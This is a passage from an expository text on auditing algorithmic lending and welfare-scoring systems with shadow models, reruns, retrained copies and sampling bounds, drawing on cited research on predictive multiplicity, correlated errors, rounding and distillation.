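With $p = 0.15$ and $\Gamma = 2$, the range is 8% to 26%. The auditor has to justify $\Gamma$ with outside knowledge, because it can't be determined from the lender's records.

The method also requires that every kind of applicant have some chance of approval. At the invented lender, the applications that staff review can meet this requirement if staff approve some and reject others that look alike. Applicants with estimates above 0.20 do not meet it, because the pipeline rejects all of them and leaves no similar borrowers to compare them with. The bounds would therefore not cover the people whom an overestimate harms most.

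### Compact's loan case

The SmartLoan-App case in Compact, KPMG's journal, combines several of these methods. To test reliability, the auditor reruns past applications through the system with the same data and settings and checks that the risk scores and decisions match the originals. The article also recommends calculating a sample of cases by hand, using the same business rules and thresholds. To test fairness, the auditor compares approval rates between groups. The article also lists the KPMG chapter's technique of replicating functionality.

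The hand calculation is similar to the stage-by-stage audit, but the article doesn't explain where the risk score would come from. Business rules can't supply it, so the auditor presumably takes it from the system. If so, the calculation checks only what happens to the score afterwards. Running the system again doesn't show whether the score is right either, because a stable model will produce the same wrong score each time.

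Sampling can also miss errors. In the invented audit, a random sample of 50 applications would have had only about a 17% chance of including any of the 37 affected decisions. A program that recalculates all 10,000 takes little more effort than one that recalculates 50.

SmartLoan-App also shows rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, such as a monthly income 500 euros higher. An auditor could test such a statement by submitting the same application with the higher income. This checks the whole system, because income may affect both the risk score and any rule that uses income directly.

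Compact advises auditors to report whether the system met the criteria at the time of the audit and to avoid implying certainty about its future performance. The explicit steps of a pipeline change only when someone edits them, so a clean result for those steps should hold until the next edit. A learned component can become less accurate without any edit if the applicants change.

### Failures that arise between the parts

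The main objection to auditing the parts separately is that every part can pass while the pipeline fails. This can happen when a threshold was chosen for an earlier component. Suppose the lender's old component underestimated risk, so that borrowers with an estimate of 0.10 defaulted 15% of the time. The lender could accept a 15% risk, so it approved everyone below 0.10. It then installs an accurate component, whose estimate of 0.10 means a 10% risk, but keeps the threshold at 0.10. Applicants with a risk between 10% and 15%, whom the lender used to approve, now go to staff.

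Both halves of the audit would miss this. The rebuilt decision step still agrees with the pipeline, and outcomes analysis shows that the new component is better than the old one. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned of this problem from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A threshold set by hand may no longer be valid after the model behind it changes.

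*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also shows that, in pipelines with several learned components, improving one model can make the system worse even after the developers retrain every model that depends on it. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which removes information that a second model needs to identify breeds. Wu and colleagues also produced the effect in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. They explain that learned models rarely have a specification. Programmers can safely replace an ordinary software module with one that meets the same specification, but other models come to rely on details of a learned model's output that nobody wrote down.

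Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers which are fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system, and that a fair system can sometimes be built from parts that look unfair. Suppose, for example, that applicants must pass two tests, and that each test passes 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 70 of 100 from group B. An auditor who examines either test alone finds no difference in pass rates. But if the same 30 people in group A fail both tests, while in group B each test fails a different 30, then 70 applicants from group A get through and only 40 from group B.

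Past decisions also shape retraining, because the lender's new training file contains only borrowers whom earlier versions of the component, or the staff, approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom have the same outcome. Retraining on them pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no opposite outcomes to offset it.

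Lenders sometimes try to correct for this with reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the training data. In the simulations of *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), labelling some rejected applicants this way recovered more than 22% of the loss due to training on accepted applicants alone. But *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that over repeated retraining such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the share of actual defaulters that the model identifies) collapses. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 96% accurate and has a recall of zero. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of one version of the component might well approve it.

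The lender's staff also decide every referred application and may be able to reverse automatic decisions. The auditor has no written rule to check their decisions against. Staff could turn down nearly every referral from one neighbourhood even if the explicit steps and the learned component all work properly. The lender needs to record both the pipeline's decision and the staff's, because if the log replaces the first with the second, the auditor can't distinguish a software fault from a deliberate override.

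### End-to-end checks

An auditor who tests the parts separately still has to test the pipeline as a whole. One check is to start from the original application forms instead of the log. The rebuilt steps take their inputs, including the default estimates, from the log, so if a data feed has put annual income in the field for monthly income, the shadow model will repeat the error.

Another check is to run the old and new versions of the pipeline on the same applications whenever the lender changes any part of it. This would reveal the outdated threshold at once, because far more applications would go to staff under the new version. The auditor should also compare the final decisions, after any overrides, with the written policy and between groups of applicants, since those are the decisions applicants receive.

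To collect the missing repayment data, the lender could take a more drastic step and approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject for a high default estimate. If it lent 500 each to 200 of them, it would risk at most 100,000 in unpaid loans and would learn how often people with estimates above 0.20 repay.

The lender might learn more for the same money by choosing cases whose outcomes would most reduce the uncertainty. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes and then revealing a selection. Revealing a targeted 16% or so of them removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the choice was random. However, Mansouri used existing records, while the lender would have to make new loans to people who may not be able to repay them. It could reasonably exclude anyone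 who fails the affordability test, but it would then still have no outcomes for that group.

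## What a second copy of a learned component can reveal

For a given applicant, let $f$ be the default estimate from the lender's component, $g$ the estimate from the auditor's second version, and $y$ the correct answer, meaning the true default rate among applicants of that kind. The component's error splits into two parts:

$$f - y = (f - g) + (g - y)$$

Comparing the component's output $f$ with the second copy's output $g$ gives the auditor the difference $f - g$. To calculate the component's error, the auditor also has to know the second copy's error.

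When Mair's auditors recalculated a payroll, they could make $g - y$ very small, because the law and the employment records determine each paycheck. A mismatch then usually meant an error in the client's program. Fitting a shadow to a learned component makes $f - g$ small instead, so the shadow ends up with almost the same error as the component. Suppose applicants of a certain kind default at a rate of 0.20 and the component predicts 0.08. A well-fitted shadow might predict 0.085, a mismatch of only 0.005 when the component's error is 0.12.

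A worse fit can help by accident. If the 0.08 comes from a quirk in a few training loans, a smoother shadow might give 0.14, and the mismatch would lead the auditor to a real fault. But the mismatch could also mean that the shadow is too simple to follow something the component got right. Auditors usually respond by fitting the shadow more closely, which removes the mismatch whether or not it pointed to a fault.

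The auditor therefore needs a standard from outside both models to judge the component. If the credit policy forbids the use of nationality, a component whose estimates change with nationality breaks the policy, whatever the true risks are. Someone who knows lending can object to a formula in which missed payments lower the estimated risk. Repayment records can show that a group's estimates are too low, which is why Tan and colleagues fitted a separate outcome model. A fitted shadow may make these faults easier to notice, but its agreement with the component is not evidence for or against them.

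### Running the same parameters again

A rerun copy contains the component's own parameters, so it should give the same estimates, and a mismatch points to a fault somewhere else. Suppose the lender has retrained its one-input logistic regression, replacing $b = -2.0$ and $w = 0.30$ with $b = -1.92$ and $w = 0.46$. The auditor runs the new parameters on recent applications and compares the results with the lender's log:

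| Missed payments | Rerun copy | Lender's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.198 |

The logged estimates match those the old parameters would give, so the lender never installed the update. Applicants with two missed payments have been going to staff when the approved version would have led to their rejection.

The pattern of mismatches helps the auditor diagnose the fault. Here every applicant is affected, and the gap in log-odds grows steadily with the number of missed payments. If a data feed entered zero whenever the credit bureau failed to respond, only some applicants would have a mismatch, and their logged estimates would all be 0.128. To catch that fault, the auditor has to take the inputs from the bureau's records rather than the lender's log.

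When an auditor reruns a copy of a learned component, the copy repeats everything the component learned, including its mistakes. But if the copy reproduces thousands of logged scores, it is very probably the model the lender uses, and the auditor can then experiment on it without touching the live system.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

Journalists ran such experiments on a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the trained model file and its source code after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included real rows of it in a file of charts. The model used 500 decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a risk score, and the city treated the top 10% of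 scores as high-risk.

The journalists first compared the scores of real men and women in the training data. Women scored 0.01 higher on average. The journalists then made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and ran the model on both. The difference grew to almost 0.02, because other characteristics had offset part of the effect of gender in the original data. The model also flagged 1.25 times as many people in the "woman" copy as in the "man" copy.

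Parents showed the opposite pattern. They were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Past scores alone would have given the over-representation figures, but the journalists needed a working copy of the model to measure the effect of changing one characteristic.

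The journalists could also change several inputs together. When they set all the inputs on Dutch proficiency to poor, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set them all to strong. Some of the resulting profiles were improbable, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for such profiles are weak evidence of how it scores real people. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the training data and got mostly similar results.

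The journalists could run the model but could not check whether its scores were right, because the city withheld the labels that recorded which people had committed fraud. Without them, the journalists could not test whether men and women with the same score broke the rules equally often. In the equation, they could calculate $f$ for anyone but had no $y$. The labels would also have been an imperfect standard, because the city had selected some people for investigation through anonymous tips or checks on particular groups.

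The training data gave grounds for doubt. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the data covered 12,707 people, of whom only 52 were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. Yet youth raised the scores more than any other attribute. The test results for language were relevant even without fraud labels, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk based on their language is indirect discrimination.

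### Retrained copies and equally good models

An auditor with the training data can also train a new model and compare it with the lender's. The new model will have different parameters even if the auditor follows the lender's procedure exactly, because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured how much models from one training procedure can differ. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All 50 were right about 76% of the time on a standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. But two of them disagreed, on average, on the labels of 16% of the test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a harder set that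 shows objects in unusual settings. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, because the procedure then doesn't determine which of those models the developer gets.

Medical models vary in the same way. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, accuracy tests could not distinguish the models within a group, with two exceptions. The share of cases on which a group's models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell group to 50% for one breast-ultrasound group.

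Two models can agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give very different risk estimates. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two such models estimate the same person's risk at 9.3% and 40%. The invented lender would approve that person at 9.3% and reject them at 40%.

A mismatch with a retrained copy is therefore poor evidence that the lender made a mistake, since the lender's model may be the better one. If the component gives an applicant 0.08 and the copy gives 0.23, the auditor learns that this applicant's loan may depend on the random seed used in training.

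Many copies can support a stronger conclusion. Suppose the auditor trains 50 models by the lender's stated procedure and calculates each one's average estimate for applicants under 25. If the lender described its procedure and data truthfully, its own component is one more model of the same kind, and the chance that it has the highest or lowest average of all 51 is 2 in 51, or about 4%. An extreme value suggests that the lender did something it has not disclosed. The disclosure must include how the lender chose the final model, because a lender that trained 20 versions and kept the most accurate did not pick at random.

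### How many errors a retrained copy exposes

For yes-or-no outcomes, two models disagree on a case exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If both have the error rate $e$ and they disagree on a share $D$ of cases, the share on which both are wrong is

$$e_{\text{both}} = e - \frac{D}{2}$$

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example that applies equally well to loans. Borrowers fall into four groups of 25, and those with exactly one of two traits default. The models are linear, so none can classify all four groups correctly.

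| Group | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay | Default |
| Second trait only | Defaulted | Default | Default | Repay | Default |
| First trait only | Defaulted | Default | Repay | Default | Default |
| Both traits | Repaid | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

Every model is 75% accurate, and any two disagree about 50 of the 100 borrowers. With $e = 0.25$ and $D = 0.5$, no two models are wrong about the same borrower. Comparing the first model with a second would therefore expose all of the first one's errors, but the auditor would still need outcomes to know which model was wrong in each case.

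Models trained on real data often make the same errors. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied records from Catalonia's prisons and found 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Although the models weighted the inputs quite differently, two picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Singh and Castillo also proved a lower bound on agreement. If each model misclassifies 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their basic models, the bound is only 54%.

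The high agreement makes the decisions less arbitrary, but it also makes a second model less useful to an auditor. If each model has an error rate of $e = 0.35$ and they disagree on a fraction $D = 0.09$ of people, both misjudge the same 30.5% of people. The second model would contradict the first on only about 13% of the first model's mistakes. Many of the shared errors are probably unavoidable, because some people with a low risk of reoffending do reoffend. The comparison can't separate these errors from faults that all the models learned from the data.

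Other models share fewer errors. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, for well-calibrated groups of networks, the disagreement rate roughly equals the error rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second copy would therefore disagree with the first on about half of the first's errors. The team's own medical models also got some cases wrong every time, so adding more copies of the same design would not reveal those errors.

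Retraining a few copies can also understate how much models disagree. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues used an exact search for linear models that were at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the best one. One such model changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one of them. When they instead trained 1,100 models with different settings, these figures were 7% and 10%. They recommend against using this simpler approach to certify that a model's predictions don't depend on arbitrary choices.

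Disagreement can still help an auditor or a lender decide which cases a person should examine. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, sent cases to experts when several equally good models gave unstable answers. This left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than relying on one model did, but moderately increased the experts' workload. They warn that the models can also agree and all be wrong. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models produces, so that the prisoner does not suffer from an arbitrary choice. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report on performance for specific individuals, which retraining could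 measure.

It is less clear how often these differences change the outcome when a human makes the final decision, as the lender's staff do for referred applications. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research has generally not tested this.

### Independent versions that fail together

Retrained copies learn from the same data, so it's not surprising that they share errors. An auditor might hope for fewer shared errors from a version that someone else wrote from scratch. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote between the versions decides the output.

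*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

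Programmers who never speak to each other can still make errors on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. The average failure rate is the mean of $\theta$, and the probability that two separately written versions both fail is

$$\text{mean}(\theta^2) = \text{mean}(\theta)^2 + \text{variance}(\theta)$$

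If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero, and two versions that each fail on 1% of inputs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If 98% of inputs cause no trouble and half of all programmers get each of the other 2% wrong, the failure rate is still 1%, but two versions fail together on 1 input in 200. For the invented lender, an applicant with no income could be one of these hard inputs, because calculating the debt-to-income ratio would require dividing by zero.

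*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the experiment's 27 versions of one program and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures. Hiring a second firm may therefore give an auditor less independence than it seems to. This weakens the evidence from agreement, but agreement still has some value because a rebuilt shadow can find mistakes that only one programmer made.

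Language models have made second versions of a program cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions. Whether these versions are independent depends partly on whether the language models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related models from Meta, and 99.87% for a pair with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. The models in this second pair were both wrong on about 22% of the test's questions. An auditor who used one of them to check the other would learn almost nothing from their agreement.

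The same research found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so an auditor who picks a more accurate second model may get a less independent one. Some of the shared errors could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the correct answer would then count as making the same error. The data came mostly from test questions, so the rate of shared errors may differ for a task such as rewriting a credit policy as code.

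*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. An auditor would therefore do better to send disagreements to a lawyer than to accept the majority's answer.

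### Differences in arithmetic

A rerun copy can also disagree with the original because the two computers round numbers differently. Let $s$ be an applicant's score, $t$ the threshold and $\delta$ the change in the score due to rounding. The decision can change only if

$$|s - t| \le |\delta|$$

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model to make 204,204 decisions in four tasks, including mortgage approval and hospital readmission, and compared the results with those of a very precise calculation.

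| How the model ran | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic, on three different processors | 0 |
| TF32, a faster format with coarser rounding, on an H100 processor | 41 |
| TF32 on an RTX 4090 processor | 39 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format for cheap large-scale use | 3,654 |

Only about 22 decisions changed on both of the processors that used TF32, so who got a different answer depended on the hardware and its software.

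An auditor can often tell rounding from a real fault by how far the case is from the threshold. Every decision that changed under TF32 had log-odds within 0.082 of the threshold. Around the lender's threshold of 0.10, that margin would cover estimates from about 0.093 to 0.108. If the component gave 0.05 and the copy 0.15, the auditor would have to look for another cause. With FP8, some decisions changed even when the score was far from the threshold. That format also rounds the parameters, so the model itself is slightly different.

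Rounding can also affect the result of an audit. Zhang and Chu tested a larger model, with 24 billion parameters, on an employment task. The model passed if its selection rates for men and women differed by at most 5 percentage points. In strict arithmetic, it selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. In FP8, it selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. When they made the FP8 version select as many people as the strict version, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again. FP8 had mainly changed how many people the model selected, and the study does not show that it made the model fairer.

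They recommend that the auditor, not the company under audit, decide in advance which formats and hardware the audit will cover. The auditor needs a copy with the lender's own settings to check its live system. A second copy, run in strict arithmetic, then shows whether those settings affect anyone's decision.

### Outputs drawn at random

Many language models are also designed so that the same parameters can give different answers to the same question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A single mismatch between the two copies therefore means little, and the auditor has to compare how often each copy gives each answer.

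Suppose the lender pays an outside provider for a language model that reads letters from employers and classifies each job as stable or unstable. To save money, the provider might switch to a smaller or compressed model without telling anyone. If the auditor can get a trusted copy of the original, it can serve as a reference for what researchers call model equality testing:

1. Choose a set of letters and use the same instructions and settings for the provider's interface and the reference copy.
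2. Collect many answers to each letter from both.
3. Calculate a number that measures how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Mix the answers to each letter together, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate the number again. Repeat this many times.
5. Conclude that the models differ if the original number is larger than, say, 95% of the numbers from the random divisions.

For the third step, the auditor can use the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $u$ and $u'$ be two answers from the interface, $v$ and $v'$ two answers from the reference copy, and $k$ a score for how similar two texts are. With averages over all such pairs, the squared discrepancy is

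$$M = \text{mean}\,k(u,u') + \text{mean}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(u,v)$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, an answer from the interface should resemble the reference copy's answers as much as it resembles other answers from the interface, and $M$ should be close to zero. For one-word answers, $k$ can be 1 when the words match and 0 otherwise. If the reference copy classifies a certain job as stable 70% of the time and the interface does so 55% of the time, $M$ is $0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$. With 20 answers from each, a 15-point gap could easily be chance. With 200 from each, the gap is about three times the typical random variation, and the test would probably detect it.

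A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why or which version is better. The provider may have swapped the model, or just run the right one at 8-bit precision (FP8). A provider that recognises the test questions could pass by answering them with the original model and using a cheaper one for everything else, so the auditor should use questions that look like ordinary traffic. Passing the test is evidence that the lender gets the model it pays for. If that model often misjudges seasonal jobs, the reference copy will too, so the test won't reveal the problem.

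### Replaying an agent's run

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. The lender might use one to collect documents before the pipeline estimates the risk of default. If the log contains every instruction, action and result, an auditor can replay the run by supplying the recorded results instead of calling the real tools.

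Replay works well for the explicit code around the model. If the lender's software is supposed to block messages to an employer until the applicant has agreed, the auditor can run the recorded actions through a rebuilt version of that rule and compare what it blocks with what the lender's software blocked. The auditor can also run a reference copy of the language model on the recorded history up to each step and calculate how probable the next recorded action was. If that probability is one in a million, the lender may have used a different model, or the log may be incomplete or altered.

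A whole run is much harder to reproduce than a single step. Even if the copy has a 95% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, it will match every action in a 20-step run only about 36% of the time. Once it chooses a different action, the replay must stop, because the log has no result for an action the agent never took.

Replay also repeats any errors in the recorded results. To find out what the agent might have done with other results, the auditor has to run it many times in a test environment and compare how often each outcome occurs. The tools in that environment need to stay fixed. If the agent searches the live database in March and again in June, the auditor can't tell whether a different outcome came from the agent or from a change in the records.

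## Whether agreement on tested cases extends to untested cases

An auditor who has compared two models on 10,000 applications has no direct evidence about whether they will agree on the next application. To expect agreement there too, the auditor needs a reason to think untested cases behave like the tested ones. In a spreadsheet, the auditor can usually find that reason in the formulas. A learned component has no written formula, so the auditor has to find a reason elsewhere.

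### How many cases determine a model

Take the small communications network again and hold its price, margins and discount rate constant. The net present value is then a linear formula in four traffic volumes:

$$N = -150 + V_{A1} + 0.8\,V_{B1} + \frac{V_{A2} + 0.8\,V_{B2}}{1.1}$$

Here $V_{A1}$ is the traffic on route A in year one, and so on. The formula contains five numbers (the constant and one multiplier for each volume), so five cases are enough to recover it. The auditor can run one case with no traffic and then one case for each volume, with the other three set to zero. The table compares the shadow model with the spreadsheet that had both the wrong margin and the overstated investment.

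| Traffic | Shadow | Spreadsheet with both errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | −150 | −190 |
| Route A in year one, 100 | −50 | −90 |
| Route B in year one, 200 | 10 | −30 |
| Route A in year two, 110 | −50 | −90 |
| Route B in year two, 220 | 10 | 10 |

The last case matches because the two errors cancel, as they did with the original inputs. But the full set of five cases will always expose a difference between two linear formulas, because linear formulas that match in all five are identical. In general, $d+1$ well-chosen cases determine a linear formula in $d$ inputs. Five cases in which all four volumes rise in proportion would be badly chosen, because they don't determine the separate multipliers. If the auditor also wants to vary the price, which multiplies every volume, it is enough to run the same five cases at two different prices, for ten cases in total.

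An auditor who knows the formula also knows where to expect its slope to change. The invented lender's credit limit is three times monthly income, up to a maximum of 15,000. Tests at incomes of 3,000 and 4,000 would confirm the multiplier but miss a mistake in the cap. Because the policy mentions the cap, the auditor knows to add a case above 5,000. A programmer may also have added an exception that the policy doesn't mention. In a spreadsheet, the auditor can look for one by searching the cells for conditional formulas.

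A function with no rule connecting one case to another is the opposite extreme. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, it has $2^{25}$ (33,554,432) cases. An auditor who tests all but one still knows nothing about the last, because one of the two functions that fit the tests gives "yes" there and the other gives "no". At 1,000 queries a second, a computer could test every case in about nine hours. With 50 inputs, it would need about 36,000 years.

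Trained models lie between these extremes, and how much auditors can infer depends on what they know about the design. Suppose again there are 25 yes-or-no inputs, and the lender reports the estimates precisely enough to calculate exact log-odds.

| What the auditor knows about the log-odds | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| They are a sum of separate effects, as in logistic regression | 26 |
| Pairs of inputs may also act together | 326 |
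| Up to three inputs may act together | 2,626 |
| Nothing | 33,554,432 |

The third row covers the sum of any number of decision trees that each ask at most three questions. The auditor tests the applicant whose answers are all "no", and then every applicant with one, two or three "yes" answers.

These savings depend on the lender having described the design accurately. Suppose the component also contains an adjustment that applies only when four particular answers are all "yes". None of the 2,626 test applicants answers "yes" to all four, so a shadow without the adjustment would match the component on every test applicant but be wrong for the applicants the adjustment affects. The auditor therefore needs some further cases, chosen without regard to the assumed design, to check whether that design is correct.

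For numerical inputs, the component and the shadow can differ only so much between tested values if both outputs change gradually. Suppose an extra 100 of monthly income can't change the log-odds by more than 0.02 in either model, and the two match at every multiple of 1,000. Every income in between is within 500 of a tested one. Each model's log-odds can move by at most 0.1 over that distance, so the two can't differ by more than 0.2. Near the lender's approval threshold, a gap of 0.2 is the difference between estimates of 0.10 and 0.12.

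This reasoning requires many more tests as inputs are added, because ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations. It also fails when a component's output jumps. An auditor who had seen only the invented component's estimates for zero, one and two missed payments would expect about 14% for three, but the component gives 27%. A tree ensemble's output jumps at every threshold, and a neural network's output can change so steeply that a limit on its slope is too loose to be useful.

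### What a clean random sample supports

Random sampling requires no knowledge of the design. Suppose the two models disagree on a share $p$ of all applications. The probability that $n$ applications drawn at random include none of the disagreements is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If they disagree on 1 application in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will miss every disagreement about 37% of the time. To turn a clean sample into an upper limit on $p$, the auditor sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves it, which gives approximately

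$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

If the shadow model and the pipeline agree on all $n$ sampled applications, the 95% upper limit on the share of applications where they disagree is about $3/n$. If the true share were above this limit, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample would be less than 5%. The limit is 1% for 300 applications and 0.1% for 3,000. A single disagreement in the sample raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 applications, the auditor needs a sample of about 30,000.

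The arithmetic is the same for a logistic regression and a network with a billion parameters, which makes it attractive for learned components. It requires the auditor to finish the shadow model before drawing the sample, since a shadow fitted to the same 3,000 applications might match the pipeline's decisions on them only because of that fitting.

The limit holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the cases. Suppose seasonal workers make up 1% of the lender's applicants and 30 of the 3,000 cases in a clean sample. The limit is 0.1% for all applicants but about 10% for seasonal workers alone, because the sample includes so few of them. If the lender then expands into a tourist region where seasonal workers are 20% of applicants, the two models could disagree on about 2% of applications there, even though they never disagreed in the original sample. An auditor who expects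 such a change can sample 3,000 seasonal workers and calculate a separate limit for them.

Using complete historical records, as O'Neil prefers, removes the sampling error for past applicants, but next year's applicants may be a different population. Invented cases, like those Mair suggested adding to real transactions, may reveal a disagreement much sooner than random ones, but they don't support a limit on $p$ because they weren't drawn at random from the population. Unless tests cover every possible input, finding no disagreement can't rule out behaviour that occurs only on rare inputs.

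### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

A shadow model can match the system it copies on thousands of ordinary cases and still fail on cases of a different kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small language models they trained to complete sequences of brackets. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type in the right order, so ([]) is valid and ([)] is not. The language had 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences nested them up to ten deep.

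To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this with attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier position in the sequence, using lists of numbers that represent the positions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention step in the second of the model's two layers. One of their methods kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences, a common way to make a network's internals small enough to plot. They then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

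When reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar structures (patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training with different bracket types). On sequences with new structures, it often gave a different answer from the original, which still closed almost every bracket correctly. An auditor who tested only familiar structures would have wrongly concluded that four dimensions captured the mechanism. On deeper nesting, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%, and a simplified version with eight dimensions did worse, failing on some brackets 11 and 12 levels deep that the original closed correctly.

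Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures to the simplification keeping only the strongest directions, which capture coarse facts such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These facts may be enough for easy sequences, but unfamiliar ones depend on finer distinctions that account for little of the variation in the training sample.

Another simplification, which put all the attention on the position with the highest weight, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. A developer who tested this version would have overestimated how well the real model handles deep nesting. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar case and still differ from it on another.

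The same team trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention unit left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in one of the other languages.

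The models were small and the experiments simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to today's systems, but the lesson about test design does. Held-out cases from the same file as the fitting data correspond to the familiar structures. The auditor of the invented lender could also leave out all applicants of one kind, such as the self-employed, fit the shadow to the rest, and measure its fidelity on the omitted group. If $R^2$ falls from 0.97 to 0.80, the first figure was too high for any applicants who differ from those in the file.

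### Students that do not match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model that is flexible enough and has enough data will match the model it is trained to copy. It studied distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". A student is a kind of fitted shadow model, although developers usually want a smaller or more accurate model rather than an audit tool.

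The assumption held in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and the student had the same design. With enough extra images to learn from, the student matched the teacher's prediction on over 99% of test images.

The result was different for a larger network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. The student again had the same design as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same parameters. Yet it agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the training set. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many methods for varying the images raised its agreement with a single student to only 86%.

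Part of that agreement did not come from copying. Two classifiers that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of cases, because both are right on at least that many. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained further students to imitate a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. An auditor who reports 86% agreement should also say how much agreement an unrelated model of similar accuracy would reach.

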